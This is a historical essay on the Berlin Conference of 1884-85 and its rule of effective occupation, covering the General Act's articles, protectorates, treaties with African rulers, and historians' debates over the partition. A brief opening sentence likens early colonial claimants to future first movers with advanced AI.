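# The Berlin Conference's rule of effective occupation and the legitimacy of first-mover territorial claims

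## The race for African territory and the Berlin Conference

The Berlin Conference, also called the Berlin West Africa Conference, brought together fourteen states from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. The delegates settled rules for trade and shipping in central Africa and agreed what a state had to do when it made a new claim on the African coast. Lawyers later called this last part the rule of "effective occupation", meaning that a state must exercise real authority in a territory to hold it, and that discovering it, marking it or claiming it on paper is not enough. By 1914 European states had claimed nearly the whole continent, and most of their rule there had ended by the late 1960s. The episode therefore shows, over several decades, what happens when a first mover, meaning a state or company that reaches and holds a resource before its rivals can, tries to turn its head start into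 a right. States or companies that expand first with advanced AI, on Earth or in space, may one day be in the same position.

### How the race began

In 1880 Europeans ruled little of Africa beyond its edges. Macmillan's *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880*, a textbook account, describes the French as established in the north and the British and Afrikaners (descendants of Dutch settlers) in the south, where they had taken much of the land from the Zulu, the Xhosa and other peoples. Europeans also had trading posts and forts along the West African coast, and Portugal loosely controlled Angola and Mozambique. The Portuguese had first landed south of the Sahara at the end of the fifteenth century, but as van der Linden (2017) points out in *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, Europeans still had little presence in the interior nearly four hundred years later.

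The quarrel that led to the Berlin Conference was about the Congo River. In 1876 Leopold II, king of the Belgians, set up an organisation to explore Africa and suppress the slave trade there. From it grew the Association internationale du Congo, which was Leopold's private venture and not a Belgian colony. Its agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, travelled the river and made treaties with chiefs, more than 450 by Stanley's later count. Leopold spoke of free trade and philanthropy, but Swanepoel's study of British archives, *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* (2025), finds that some of these treaties gave the Association monopolies.

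France had its own explorer on the Congo, Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza. He had made a treaty with Makoko, a ruler near Stanley Pool, without full powers to sign for the French government. France ratified the treaty anyway in November 1882, making it a claim of the French state.

Some historians trace that decision to Britain's occupation of Egypt a few months before, arguing that France wanted compensation in West Africa for its lost influence there. The timing fits, but others reply that French forces were already pushing inland from Senegal in 1879, three years too early for the occupation to have been the cause. Swanepoel thinks France mainly wanted to protect its commerce. The occupation did spoil relations between Britain and France, and Percy Anderson of the British Foreign Office wrote that fear of France was the main influence on British policy after 1883.

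That fear led Britain to agree by treaty to recognise Portugal's claim to the mouth of the Congo, which was the oldest. According to the older history *Europe and Africa*, Portugal had asked for this recognition every few years since 1846, and Britain had always refused. In return, Portugal agreed to low tariffs, equal treatment for British traders and a joint Anglo-Portuguese commission to regulate shipping. Craven (2015), in *Between law and history*, dates the treaty to 1883, but the two governments were still negotiating then. The official record, UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain and Portugal, respecting the Rivers Congo and Zambesi*, gives the date of signing as 26 February 1884 and leaves the date of entry into force blank.

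Britain and Portugal tried to settle control of the mouth of the Congo between themselves, but their treaty never took effect because they needed the other powers' agreement. British merchants disliked it, Leopold worked against it, and France and Germany refused to accept it. On 26 June 1884 Lord Edmond Fitzmaurice, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the other powers' objections made ratification useless (*Portugal the Congo Treaty*).

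### The conference and its General Act

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, and Jules Ferry, the French foreign minister, took up the matter from there. Both had grievances against Britain, France over Egypt and Germany over Cameroon, south-west Africa and the Pacific. Between April and October 1884 they worked out an agenda of three points:

1. freedom of trade in the basin and mouths of the Congo;
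2. free navigation of the Congo and the Niger, on the principles that the Congress of Vienna had adopted for international rivers in Europe;
3. the formalities that would make new occupations on the African coasts effective.

The agenda was narrower than the conference's later fame suggests. Craven observes that the third point covered only new occupations on the coast, and little of the coast remained unclaimed. The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, still hesitated, accepting the invitation only "in principle" until he learned how the organisers meant to discuss the three points.

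The fourteen states at the conference were Germany, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden-Norway, Britain, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Only Britain, France, Germany and Portugal had a direct interest in the Congo basin.

No African ruler took part in the conference. The main European governments acknowledged the full sovereignty of Zanzibar, the sultanate on the east coast, but did not invite it, so ignorance of African states cannot fully explain the omission. The omission looks odder given Article 1 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, in which the powers extended their free-trade zone to the Indian Ocean, conceded that it would bind an independent sovereign state there only if that state approved, and promised to use their good offices to get the approval. A German archive guide, Potsdam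 University of Applied Sciences' *West African Conference (Berlin Congo Conference 1884/85)*, lists a file on the accession of the Sultan of Zanzibar, among others, to the conference's resolutions, so his role seems to have been to consider joining an agreement that others had already written.

The General Act has 38 articles in seven chapters, and 21 of the 38 concern the navigation of two rivers.

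Articles 1 to 8 set up the free-trade zone, a belt across the middle of Africa from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean. Ships of every nation could enter, no power could grant a monopoly, and goods came in free of import duty, though the powers could reconsider this exemption after twenty years. In Article 6 the powers bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to help suppress slavery. Article 9 barred the slave trade from the Congo basin. Under Articles 10 to 12, the signatories agreed to respect neutrality wherever the governing power declared it.

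Articles 13 to 25 of the General Act opened the Congo to all merchant ships under an international commission, which the powers never set up. Articles 26 to 33 opened the Niger on similar terms but left Britain and France to apply them on their own stretches of the river. Only two of the 38 articles, 34 and 35, contain the rules on new coastal occupations. The last three articles cover amendment, accession and ratification. According to UK Parliament's *General Act of the Conference at Berlin*, the Act came into force on 19 April 1886.

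The Berlin Act never bound the United States. American delegates signed it, but President Grover Cleveland did not ask the Senate to approve it. He told Congress on 8 December 1885, in a message reprinted in the *State of the Union Addresses of Grover Cleveland*, that the delegates had gone to Berlin only to deliberate. He objected in particular to helping enforce neutrality in the Congo valley, which he called "an alliance whose responsibilities we are not in a position to assume".

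The Act also did not divide the continent, and historians still dispute how much it had to do with the partition that followed. Bargaining over land at the mouth of the Congo took place outside the formal sessions. Portugal kept the south bank there and an enclave to the north, while Leopold's Association, which had no official seat at the conference, gained the largest share of the Congo basin.

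### Title, recognition, protectorate and terra nullius

Four legal terms run through all of these disputes, and governments at the time did not always use them consistently.

*Title* is the legal ground on which a state holds a territory. A state might base its title on discovery, occupation, or cession (transfer by treaty). Portugal had the oldest claim to the lower Congo, but Swanepoel notes that opposition from other European powers had prevented it from occupying the territory, so its case for title rested on history rather than possession. Van der Linden finds that during the partition Europeans relied mainly on treaties of cession and protection with African rulers. They used these treaties to acquire both sovereignty over territory and ownership of land, which are easily confused.

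*Recognition* is another government's acceptance that a claim or a state is valid. Governments can grant it for reasons that have little to do with conditions in the territory, as they did with the Association. The United States recognised the Association's flag as that of a friendly government on 22 April 1884, in return for a promise of free trade. France followed a day later, in exchange for first refusal on the Association's lands if Leopold ever had to sell them. British officials doubted that there was any state to recognise. Granville wrote in November that the Association contained elements from which a state might be made, and an under-secretary, Sir Julian Pauncefote, proposed treating it as an "inchoate state". Bismarck pressed Britain to recognise the flag, and it did so in December.

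In a *protectorate* the local ruler keeps some authority while an outside power controls at least the territory's foreign relations. In 1884 the British consul Edward Hewett was making protectorate treaties in the Niger delta, on a model that apparently came from an agreement with the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar. The Queen offered her protection, and the rulers promised to make no agreements with other foreign powers and gave British consuls jurisdiction over British subjects. The model did not mention British sovereignty. Granville thought this was the essential difference from annexation, since a protectorate acknowledged "the right of the aborigines, or other actual inhabitants, to their own country". But just before the conference Anderson, whose department handled these treaties, noted that Germany read very similar ones as creating an exclusive German protectorate, and asked what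 view Britain should take of its own. If the Foreign Office was unsure what the treaties meant, the two sides in the delta probably did not understand them in the same way.

*Terra nullius* is land that the law treats as belonging to no sovereign and therefore open to occupation, even if people live there. The Congo basin was full of people, but jurists disagreed about whether any of them had sovereignty. The Belgian lawyer Ernest Nys argued that the chiefs had it and had passed it to the Association by treaty. The English jurist John Westlake held that "uncivilised tribes" had no sovereignty to pass on, because a stream "cannot rise higher than its source", and that their treaties could give a European power at most a moral title. In his view, Stanley's 450 treaties could not by themselves have conveyed any territory.

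Craven describes the difficulty this created for the colonial powers. They claimed land by occupation, which assumed that nobody was sovereign there, but they also signed treaties of protection, which assumed that somebody was competent to sign them. The General Act did not settle the matter, and its use of the word "occupation" does not amount to declaring Africa terra nullius.

### Lawful, accepted, justified

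Calling a territorial claim "legitimate" can mean that it was lawful (it satisfied the law in force), accepted (others treated it as valid) or justified (others had good moral reason to treat it as valid).

Portugal's claim shows that a claim's legal merit, its acceptance by other powers and its moral legitimacy can differ widely. Portugal's legal case, strong or weak, rested on the same history in February 1884 as in 1846. Britain had rejected the claim for nearly forty years but accepted it in 1884 because France had reached the river. France and Germany continued to reject it. Even an agreement among all three governments could not have settled whether Portugal ought to govern the people who lived there.

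Whether colonial rule was lawful depends on which law one applies, but its critics need not rely on later law. Van der Linden asks whether the colonial powers broke the treaties they had signed with African rulers. If they did, they acted unlawfully by a standard of their own time.

On 31 January 1885 John Kasson, an American delegate, told the conference that the law should require a power taking possession of a country to have the voluntary consent of its people, unless they had provoked the aggression. Nys also insisted on consent, but partly to protect Leopold rather than for humanitarian reasons. If the Congo state owed its sovereignty to the chiefs, then the powers at Berlin had not created it and could not later change its obligations.

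Recognition of the Association is a clearer case of acceptance without justification. In February 1885, while the conference was still sitting, Granville learned that the Association's agents had flogged Hausa workers from the Gold Coast, who were British subjects, for running away from a station. Each received 100 blows, and the ringleader died after 600. Britain did not withdraw its recognition, and Swanepoel reports that in April Granville let Leopold hire Sierra Leoneans to replace the Hausa workers.

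Whether a territorial claim was accepted also depends on who had to accept it. The delegates at Berlin were thinking of rival powers. A state making a new claim on the African coast had to notify the other signatories, but not the people living there.

Those people are a second audience. Most of them had not yet had occasion to accept or reject a claim in 1885, because the Association's stations were far apart and the colonial presence was small. Origins' *1885*, an essay in an Ohio State University history magazine, describes that presence as scarce. Some African rulers did sign treaties, and used them to play European powers against one another. Signing was a kind of acceptance, but it tells us little about what their subjects thought or how long the rulers meant it to last. By 1903 one witness in the Congo, Frank Teva Clark, was testifying that white men had come "to steal everything they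 want from the people".

Later courts and generations are the third audience, and no claimant in 1885 could bargain with them. In 1971 Judge Ammoun of the International Court of Justice called the conference a "monstrous blunder" that had erased African sovereignty. The German Federal Foreign Office, whose civil servants organised the meeting, now describes colonialism in *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* as a source of injustice and "horrible crimes", and accepts a share of the responsibility.

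## What the rule of effective occupation required

The rule consists of two sentences in the General Act, Articles 34 and 35, neither of which contains the phrase "effective occupation." The word "effective" appears only in the heading of their chapter, which refers to the "essential conditions" for new occupations on the African coasts. The wording matters because governments and lawyers soon read more into these articles than the delegates had agreed to.

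### Telling the other powers

Article 34 applied to any power that "henceforth takes possession" of land on the African coast outside its existing possessions, including a power that had none before, and to any power that assumed a protectorate there. The power had to notify the other signatories at the time it acted. The English text from UK Parliament gives the purpose as enabling them to "make good any claims of their own".

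The article does not list what a notification must contain, but the commission that worked on the draft reported that a notification was inseparable from "a certain determination of limits" and that interested powers could always ask for more information (quoted in Westlake, 1914, *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law*). A claimant therefore had to state, at least roughly, where its claim ended.

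A government that received a notification did not have to accept the claim. When the conference took up the two articles on 31 January 1885, Kasson wanted it understood that the signatories could still decide what else a claimant must show before they recognised an occupation. Busch, the German under-secretary in the chair, answered that the commission had unanimously taken the same view. Notification thus gave rivals an early chance to object, but recognition remained as political as before.

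### Establishing authority

In Article 35 the signatories "recognize the obligation to insure the establishment of authority" in the regions they occupied on the coast. That authority had to be strong enough to protect "existing rights" and, where the powers had agreed on it, free trade and the free passage of goods. This was a modest standard, since a power needed enough police and courts to protect property and any free trade it had promised, but did not have to settle the land or administer every village.

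The delegates left "existing rights" undefined. Westlake's example is a European who had acquired land from its African owners before any European state ruled there. The state that later became sovereign had to respect that property, and if the owner was another state's subject, that state could insist on it. The term is broad enough to include Africans' own land rights. But no African ruler had signed the Act, and Westlake thought international law left the treatment of "uncivilised" peoples to the conscience of whichever state governed them. The powers' promise in Article 6 to watch over the "native tribes" applied only in the free-trade zone.

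It is unclear whether a power that neglected this duty would lose its claim. The Belgian government thought it would. Its explanatory statement of March 1885 to the lower house of parliament, in the Chambre des Représentants' *Acte général de la conférence de Berlin*, describes a new possession as valid only if it is effective. The chapter heading supports that reading, but Article 35 only places an obligation on a power that has already occupied a region, and does not make loss of title the penalty for a breach. Bismarck was more careful. In his closing speech, recorded in the minutes in the Chambre des Représentants' *Acte général de la Conférence de Berlin. Protocole N° 10*, he spoke of "formalities" and of a new rule that would help to remove causes of conflict between states.

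The historian Sybil Crowe, quoted by Craven, took the least generous view of the guarantees, describing them as "little more than a simple promise to notify" the other powers of an acquisition after making it. This is slightly unfair to Article 35, in which the powers accepted a duty to govern, but she was right that they provided no means of enforcing it.

### What the delegates left out

Both articles applied only to new acquisitions, so a power owed nothing under them for its "present possessions", however weak its control over them. Swanepoel repeats an earlier historian's suggestion that the insistence on effective occupation was probably meant only to cancel Portugal's "ancient but shadowy claims" to half the African coastline. If so, the articles were poorly drafted, because Portugal could answer that those coasts were already present possessions, and the delegates had not defined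 possession.

The articles also applied only to the coast, without defining how far inland it extended, and they set no deadline for occupation. Two jurists, the Italian Pasquale Fiore and the American David Dudley Field, each proposed a limit of twenty-five years for turning a discovery into real possession, but no such limit became law. Westlake doubted that a fixed term would help much, because it would not settle how much land a single station could preserve for its owner during those years. He preferred a standard that varied with circumstances, since a gold rush needs a government sooner than scattered herding settlements do.

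There was also no judge to decide whether an occupation was effective. In Article 12, the powers agreed to mediation, with optional arbitration, for serious disputes connected with the Congo free-trade zone. The chapter on occupations had no such provision, so elsewhere on the coast a government that thought a rival's authority insufficient could only protest, bargain or threaten.

### Older grounds of title

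Europeans had argued for centuries before 1885 about whether a state could claim land it did not occupy. Pope Nicholas V granted Guinea to the king of Portugal in 1454, and in 1493 Alexander VI granted the Spanish monarchs all lands beyond a line a hundred leagues west of the Azores. Protestant states did not accept such grants. Elizabeth I made the argument for effective occupation about three hundred years before the Berlin delegates met. When the Spanish ambassador complained about Francis Drake's expedition, she replied that Spain had rights only where its people had settled, and that touching "here and there upon a coast" and naming a few capes gave it none.

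Discovery lasted longer as a ground of title, though seldom alone. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh* (1823), Chief Justice John Marshall held that discovery had given a European government title against all other European governments, and that the government could complete this title by possession. Lawyers came to call this an inchoate title, meaning a right to finish occupying a place within a reasonable time and to keep rivals out meanwhile. States announced their intention to occupy through symbolic acts such as planting a flag, and they could not claim rights from a discovery they kept secret.

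The Berlin rule was a small advance on earlier practice. Publicity was already required, and the new element was sending a notice directly to named governments. Westlake judged that the conference "took no great step in advance" on this point but had acted wisely, because titles need certainty. He preferred occupation to vaguer grounds for the same reason, because a title should rest on facts to which one can apply "a yard measure". It is easy to check whether a town has a magistrate, but much harder to measure influence. The Portuguese statesman J. B. de Martens Ferrão relied on influence in 1890, during the dispute that Portugal lost to Britain, when he argued that discovery and rudimentary trade with African peoples could preserve a claim without occupation.

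Some lawyers wanted a stricter and wider rule. In 1888 the Institut de droit international, a private association of international lawyers, adopted a non-binding declaration as a model for governments. It covered territory beyond the African coasts, and it made a responsible local authority, with the means to keep order, part of taking possession itself. The Berlin Act made ensuring such an authority a duty that followed occupation. The Institut's version would have made it harder to claim territory first and govern it later.

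### Why Britain wanted protectorates exempt

The first draft of Article 35 covered protectorates as well as occupations. The British ambassador, Sir Edward Malet, proposed removing the reference to protectorates. Busch agreed, saying that the deleted words put protected territories under the same conditions as occupied ones. A power that declared a protectorate on the coast therefore still had to announce it, but had no duty under Article 35 to establish authority there.

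Britain had a legal reason for wanting this. The Niger delta treaties let its consuls try only British subjects and foreigners who had accepted British protection. Britain would have needed courts with power over French and German traders, and over Africans, to protect everyone's existing rights. Granville resisted that step, writing to Malet on 14 January 1885 that a protecting power should assume no more territorial rights than it needed to maintain its paramount authority and carry out its duties.

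Swanepoel describes traditional British policy as securing just enough influence to stop other powers from discriminating against British interests. Such influence cost little, but a duty to govern would have made it expensive.

Craven finds that the other governments demanded effective occupation mainly because of Britain's practice of claiming only consular jurisdiction, and cites an August 1884 letter about it from Baron de Courcel, the French ambassador in Berlin, to Ferry. In September Bismarck wrote to Courcel that Germany and France agreed on fixing formalities for taking possession in Africa, according to the index of *Das Staatsarchiv* (1886), a German collection of official papers. However, Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*, a textbook page, presents the two countries as disagreeing over how far the rule should reach, with Germany, the newcomer, wanting strict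 conditions for any legal right to territory.

Germany did not get the clear criteria it had wanted. According to Swanepoel, this was because Bismarck came to see German and British interests as complementary. By then Germany had its own protectorates in Togoland and Cameroon, so a lighter duty for protectorates suited it too.

The exemption, which historians often call a British diplomatic triumph, soon lost some of its value. The jurist W. E. Hall believed that every state at Berlin except Britain thought a protectorate included the right to judge other states' subjects. In 1890, at a conference in Brussels on the slave trade, Britain joined the others in declaring that the best remedy was to organise administration, courts and armed forces in African territories under "the sovereignty or protectorate" of civilised nations. Hall and Westlake both concluded that a protectorate on the African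 coast carried the same duty as Article 35. Westlake admitted that he could not derive this duty from the article itself. He based it on "the nature of the case", reasoning that a power which keeps every other government out must provide one itself.

### Treaties and the "colonial protectorate"

Because declaring a protectorate required so little, explorers and company agents collected signed treaties to support such declarations. Joseph Thomson was making treaties in Sokoto and Gandu for the National African Company while the conference was still meeting, and Carl Peters was doing the same in East Africa for a German colonial society. According to Craven, the treaties of the National African Company, later the Royal Niger Company, often ceded more authority to it than Britain could assume under a protectorate, and Britain decided that it had to establish a protectorate before granting the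 company a charter.

How far such a treaty expressed agreement depended on its terms. Westlake gives two British examples. In one, from September 1889, the Makololo chiefs near Lake Nyasa promised peace, let British subjects trade and own property under local law, agreed to refer disputes with them to a British representative, and agreed not to cede territory to anyone else without British consent. They ceded no sovereignty, and Westlake thought they could understand everything in the treaty.

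A year later Umtasa, a ruler in Manica, signed a grant giving the British South Africa Company the right to build docks, tramways and telephone systems, to carry on banking, and to mint coin. Westlake dismissed the grant as "a farrago which must have been mere jargon to" Umtasa. Umtasa also agreed to whatever the British or the Portuguese asked of him, depending on which of them had troops at his village. When Britain and Portugal finally settled their boundary, they ran it through his country.

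The meaning of "protectorate" was changing. In the older sense, a protectorate joined two states, and the weaker one kept an international existence. Britain controlled the foreign affairs of the Ionian Islands, for example, but the islands were not at war with Russia when Britain fought in the Crimea. Craven dates a newer form, the "colonial protectorate", to the Berlin Conference. It allowed the protecting power to treat territory as though the local ruler had ceded it. Westlake, who denied that "uncivilised" peoples formed states, concluded that the protecting power had the full powers of sovereignty, except perhaps the power to transfer the territory to someone else.

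"The power of names is great," he wrote, and he was frank about why governments still avoided the word "colony". Other powers would more easily accept a protectorate over a vast area that nobody had begun to occupy, and a government that tired of the task could give up a protectorate with less embarrassment.

### Hinterlands and spheres of influence

A foothold on the coast could also support a claim to the land behind it, the hinterland. Colonial powers had long made such claims in America. James I's 1609 charter for Virginia covered two hundred miles of coast on either side of Cape Comfort, and everything inland from there to the west and north-west. The Georgia charter of 1732 extended to the Pacific. Some lawyers proposed more precise limits, such as the watershed of the rivers that met the sea on the occupied coast, or a line halfway between two powers' settlements.

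Westlake thought the indefinite hinterland the most extravagant of these claims. For complete title he followed the German jurist Franz von Holtzendorff, who held that a state can appropriate only as much land as it can regularly govern in peacetime with the means it has there. Few African claims of the 1880s would have met this standard. Westlake agreed with another German, Heinrich Geffcken, that even the Congo state could hardly be sovereign over two million square kilometres, much of it unexplored, although other states had acknowledged its borders. In their view, recognition had come before title, which only actual government could give.

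Spheres of influence avoided the rule of effective occupation because they were not claims to territory. Two powers drew a line, and each promised to stay on its own side. In April 1886 Britain and Germany drew one through the western Pacific, and each agreed not to acquire territory, accept protectorates or interfere with the other's influence beyond it. Neither had to govern its side or consult the people who lived there. But such agreements bound only the powers that made them. If France had landed on the British side, the agreement with Germany would have given Britain no legal basis for objecting.

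Governments nevertheless began to treat spheres of influence as property, without taking any of the steps in Articles 34 and 35. In May 1894 Britain leased to the Congo state some African territory where, according to Westlake, it had only promises from Germany and Italy to keep out. He objected that nobody can lease more than he has. Germany and Italy did not complain about the lease, although Germany forced the cancellation of another clause in the same agreement.

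### Could Africans give or refuse consent?

Most of these methods depended on treaties, which assumed that African rulers had sovereignty to cede, while occupation assumed that they had none. Governments relied on the first assumption when they cited a treaty against a rival, and on the second when they took land without one. In December 1884 British officials asked Sir Edward Hertslet of the Foreign Office whether annexation required the inhabitants' consent. He replied that consent "would not appear to be necessary on all occasions", and that annexation and protection had become hard to tell apart.

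Kasson approved the two articles as a first step, "well directed though short", but called for the inhabitants' consent and warned that a power might make an occupation effective by violence contrary to justice and law. Busch answered that consent was a delicate matter on which the conference hesitated to express an opinion, and offered to print Kasson's views in the minutes. The delegates took the matter no further.

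Kasson's principle happened to suit Leopold. A Belgian biographical entry, *Kasson, John A*, records that Kasson had arranged for Henry Sanford, who had long-standing ties to the Association, to join him as a delegate, and that Sanford and Stanley briefed him. The Association based its case on treaties. The Belgian foreign minister's report to parliament, in the Chambre des Représentants' *Déclarations du 23 février 1885*, traces the Association's territories and sovereign rights to agreements with chiefs. A rule that made consent the source of title would have strengthened that case against Portugal's older claim. This helps explain why the principle had some unexpected supporters, though it does not make the principle wrong or Kasson insincere.

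Westlake defended the conference's silence on the inhabitants' consent on practical grounds. If consent were a legal condition, any rival could attack a title by asking whether tribal custom allowed land to pass to strangers, whether the chief or the elders had authority to cede it, and whether they had used the right formalities. He argued that Europeans knew too little to settle such questions and would have fought over them, and that the inhabitants would have suffered from the fighting. He described governments' behavior fairly, since they did look for flaws in each other's treaties. His argument is weaker as a case for having no rule at all, because the same difficulties arise whenever people buy land under a foreign law, and buyers still need the seller's agreement.

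Westlake also argued that people who had never lived under a European type of government could not transfer the right to establish one, though they could transfer any property or power they understood. He considered a society civilised if its authorities could provide a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home, a test that the Asian empires passed and most African societies failed.

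Even if one accepts all this, the image shows only that such a treaty could not convey European sovereignty, not where else that sovereignty came from. Westlake thought nobody could prevent white settlers and traders from arriving. He held that sovereignty came from the need for a government once they had arrived and from meeting conditions that the "civilised world" recognised, which in effect made the other claimants its source.

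The jurists on the other side included Édouard Engelhardt, Charles Salomon and Gaston Jèze, who all gave priority to transfer by agreement and found annexation without consent hard to justify. Engelhardt asked the Institut to declare that arrangements with native chiefs should become the rule when a state occupied "non-civilised" territory. Ferdinand von Martitz, who reported to the Institut on the subject, took Westlake's side. He replaced the Roman term *res nullius*, a thing without an owner, with *territorium nullius*. Craven sees this change as a sign that lawyers now thought inhabited land was open to occupation if nobody they counted as sovereign held it.

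Nys, in defending the Congo state, stated the strictest test, which required consent to be free, informed and in keeping with the customs of the country. Umtasa's grant would clearly fail this test, and many of the Association's own treaties might too. Biographers of Stanley still dispute whether those treaties transferred sovereignty.

### A worked example

Suppose that in the summer of 1886, a few months after the Act came into force, a power bound by it claims an unclaimed strip of African coast outside the free-trade zone.

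If a power claims the strip as a colony, both articles apply. It must notify the other signatories when it takes possession and state the limits of its claim, and it should expect requests for more detail. It must then establish enough authority to protect existing rights, including those of foreign traders already there. It has no deadline for doing this and does not need the inhabitants' consent. The other powers may still refuse to recognise the colony. If the strip were inside the zone, the claimant would also have to allow free trade, grant no monopolies and accept the promises about the "native tribes" in Article 6.

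If the claimant declares a protectorate over the same strip of coast, it sends the same notification and has no further duties under Articles 34 and 35. A French or German trader robbed on the beach cannot invoke Article 35, although his government may argue, as Hall and Westlake did, that a power which excludes other governments must provide some protection itself. A treaty with the local ruler would normally be the claimant's best evidence, although Article 34 does not require one.

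The power might then extend its claim 300 kilometres inland. If it presents the whole area as one coastal possession, it should describe the inland boundary in its notification, and its rivals can demand proof of authority throughout. If it waits and claims the interior separately, it can argue that the land is not on the coast and that Articles 34 and 35 therefore do not require it to notify anyone or govern the area. Under Westlake's general principles, it would then have at most an inchoate title, which a rival could defeat if the power took too long to establish real government. It was cheaper to agree with the nearest rival that the interior lay in the claiming power's sphere, and to send officials later.

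## Whether the rule governed or hastened the partition

The rule applied only to the coasts, and a government that called its new possession a protectorate had only to notify the other powers by letter. Several historians have concluded that such a rule changed almost nothing. Crowe, who wrote one of the first histories of the conference, thought the conference's importance in international law had been grossly exaggerated. In a passage that Craven reprints, she compared the powers' aims with the results. They promised free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation of the Congo and the Niger, but monopolistic systems of trade grew up in both regions. They meant to put the centre of Africa under international control, but it became Belgian. They left neutrality in the Congo basin optional, only Leopold's state chose it, and Germany violated it in 1914. Europeans had already seized nearly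 all of the coasts to which the rules on new occupations applied.

In a 1991 history, Thomas Pakenham agreed that the General Act lacked any means of enforcement. He added that the Scramble, as the race for African land came to be known, had brought about the conference, although people believed the reverse. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) quotes the historian Henk Wesseling, who wrote more bluntly that partition "was explicitly rejected by the conference".

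International lawyers tend to give Berlin more weight. Antony Anghie argues that the conference turned Africa into a "conceptual terra nullius", ranked African claims to sovereignty below European ones, and so supplied the ideology of colonial rule. His case rests largely on what the delegates took for granted. Jörg Fisch observed that the delegates set conditions for keeping African land without explaining what entitled them to take it.

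Crowe and Anghie partly address different questions, since Crowe asks what the rules made governments do and Anghie asks what the rules made look lawful. But they disagree about how much governments needed the conference. Fisch notes that Europeans already accepted a right of conquest and, strictly speaking, needed no new justification, although they felt there ought to be one. Governments also kept signing treaties with African rulers for years after 1885, which would have been pointless if they had thought the land belonged to nobody. Anghie's phrase describes how some jurists reasoned after the conference better than it describes how foreign ministries bargained.

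### Free trade as a cause of colonies

Craven thinks both camps have neglected the Act's trade provisions, which are its longest part. Colonial governments normally relied on customs duties for revenue. The powers banned import duties and monopolies in the Congo basin, where there was little else to tax because few Europeans lived there and few people used money. Craven argues that these terms seemed designed to keep the peace by making a colony there not worth having.

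Free trade on the Congo needed a government. Goods could not reach the interior in quantity without a railway around the cataracts below Stanley Pool, and investors would not pay for one without police and courts to protect it. The money for police and courts had to come from the trade. Some officials foresaw this problem. In October 1884 a British Foreign Office official named Lister wrote in an internal note that European powers would almost have to annex the whole course of the Congo before they could establish free commerce on it.

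Leopold's state took on the job and ran short of money. Belgium lent it 25 million francs in 1890 and another seven million in 1895, and Leopold persuaded the powers to let him charge a 10 per cent import duty. In September 1891 his administration declared all "vacant" land to be state property, along with its ivory and rubber. A trader who bought either from Africans could then be charged with possessing stolen goods. The administration also made Africans carry loads, paddle boats and gather rubber in place of paying tax, and enforced this with notorious brutality. On Craven's account, the limits meant to guarantee free trade pushed Leopold towards monopoly and violence.

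This argument connects the philanthropic clauses with the atrocities, whereas Crowe only sets them side by side. It is less convincing about how much the clauses were to blame. Leopold's administration seized the vacant land after the powers had relaxed the ban on duties, so the ban cannot have directly forced the seizure. Britain, Germany and Italy had interests at the eastern end of the same free-trade zone, but Craven does not trace a similar sequence there. The argument also cannot explain the rush for land in West Africa outside the zone, where the ban did not apply.

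### When the borders took shape

Historians have long denied that the delegates at Berlin drew Africa's borders, but they did not back this up with counts. The political scientists Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet examined all 107 borders between pairs of territories on the colonial map of about 1960. Using treaties, colonial documents and more than a hundred histories, they recorded when governments first drew each line, when they last made a major change to it, and what it followed on the ground. A major change meant moving a district or province across the line, adding a new stretch, or replacing one kind of line with another, such as a meridian with a river. They also used historical maps from three dates to measure how much land Europeans claimed. "Interior" in this table means land more than 300 kilometres from the coast.

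| Year | Borders first drawn by then | Borders in final form | Interior claimed by Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| 1895 | 55% | 25% | 58% |
| 1902 | 70% | 36% | 90% |

The median year for a border's first version was 1891, and for its last major change 1908. In 1887, two years after the conference, Europeans claimed only 14 per cent of the interior excluding Leopold's state, which accounted for much of what they claimed there. They claimed only 56 per cent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast. This seems lower than Crowe's remark about the coasts would suggest, but that strip extends far beyond the shore, and governments could hold the harbours without claiming the land behind them.

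The Congo state was the only territory whose frontiers emerged from Berlin. Apart from the stretches along the Congo River, those frontiers were mostly straight lines, and governments later revised most of them. They moved the western and northern frontiers to the Ubangi and Mbomou rivers, and the eastern frontier to Lake Kivu and the Ruzizi River after Germany learned that the kingdom of Rwanda reached that far.

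These dates should refute what the historian Paul Nugent calls the "stubborn myth" that the delegates divided Africa. They do not rule out Anghie's view, or any milder claim that Berlin gave governments the rules they used afterwards, because diplomats drawing a line in 1908 could still have been following principles from 1885. Finding out whether they were requires looking at how they argued.

### One treaty for a whole kingdom

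Governments disputing land in the interior argued mostly about treaties. Paine and colleagues find that the powers came to accept what a British official called "the principle of suzerainty" during a quarrel with France in 1896. A suzerain is a ruler to whom other rulers owe allegiance. A European power that had a recognised treaty with a suzerain had rights over everything that ruler governed, including places no European had visited. A treaty with a subordinate chief was worth much less, because a rival could object that the chief had no territory of his own to sign for.

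The principle gave each government a reason to find out how far an African kingdom reached. Britain's Royal Niger Company obtained a treaty with the Caliph of Sokoto in 1885, and France agreed in 1890 that Britain should have whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto". Neither government knew what territory that included, so they drew a straight line from the Niger to Lake Chad. The French then gathered evidence that several states north of Sokoto had never submitted to it. One was Maradi, where a Hausa ruling family had settled after the caliphate drove it out of Katsina. France used this evidence to move the line south, and by 1904 the two governments described the border by towns, roads and a point 15 kilometres south of Maradi.

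Articles 34 and 35, which set out the rule, do not mention treaties with African rulers. Paine and colleagues argue that governments filled in the vague rule by accepting such treaties as grounds for a claim, and they note that a treaty seldom meant that the European signatory governed the territory. France signed a treaty in 1881 with Futa Jalon, a state in what is now Guinea, and got Portugal to recognise its protectorate there, but did not defeat the state militarily until 1896.

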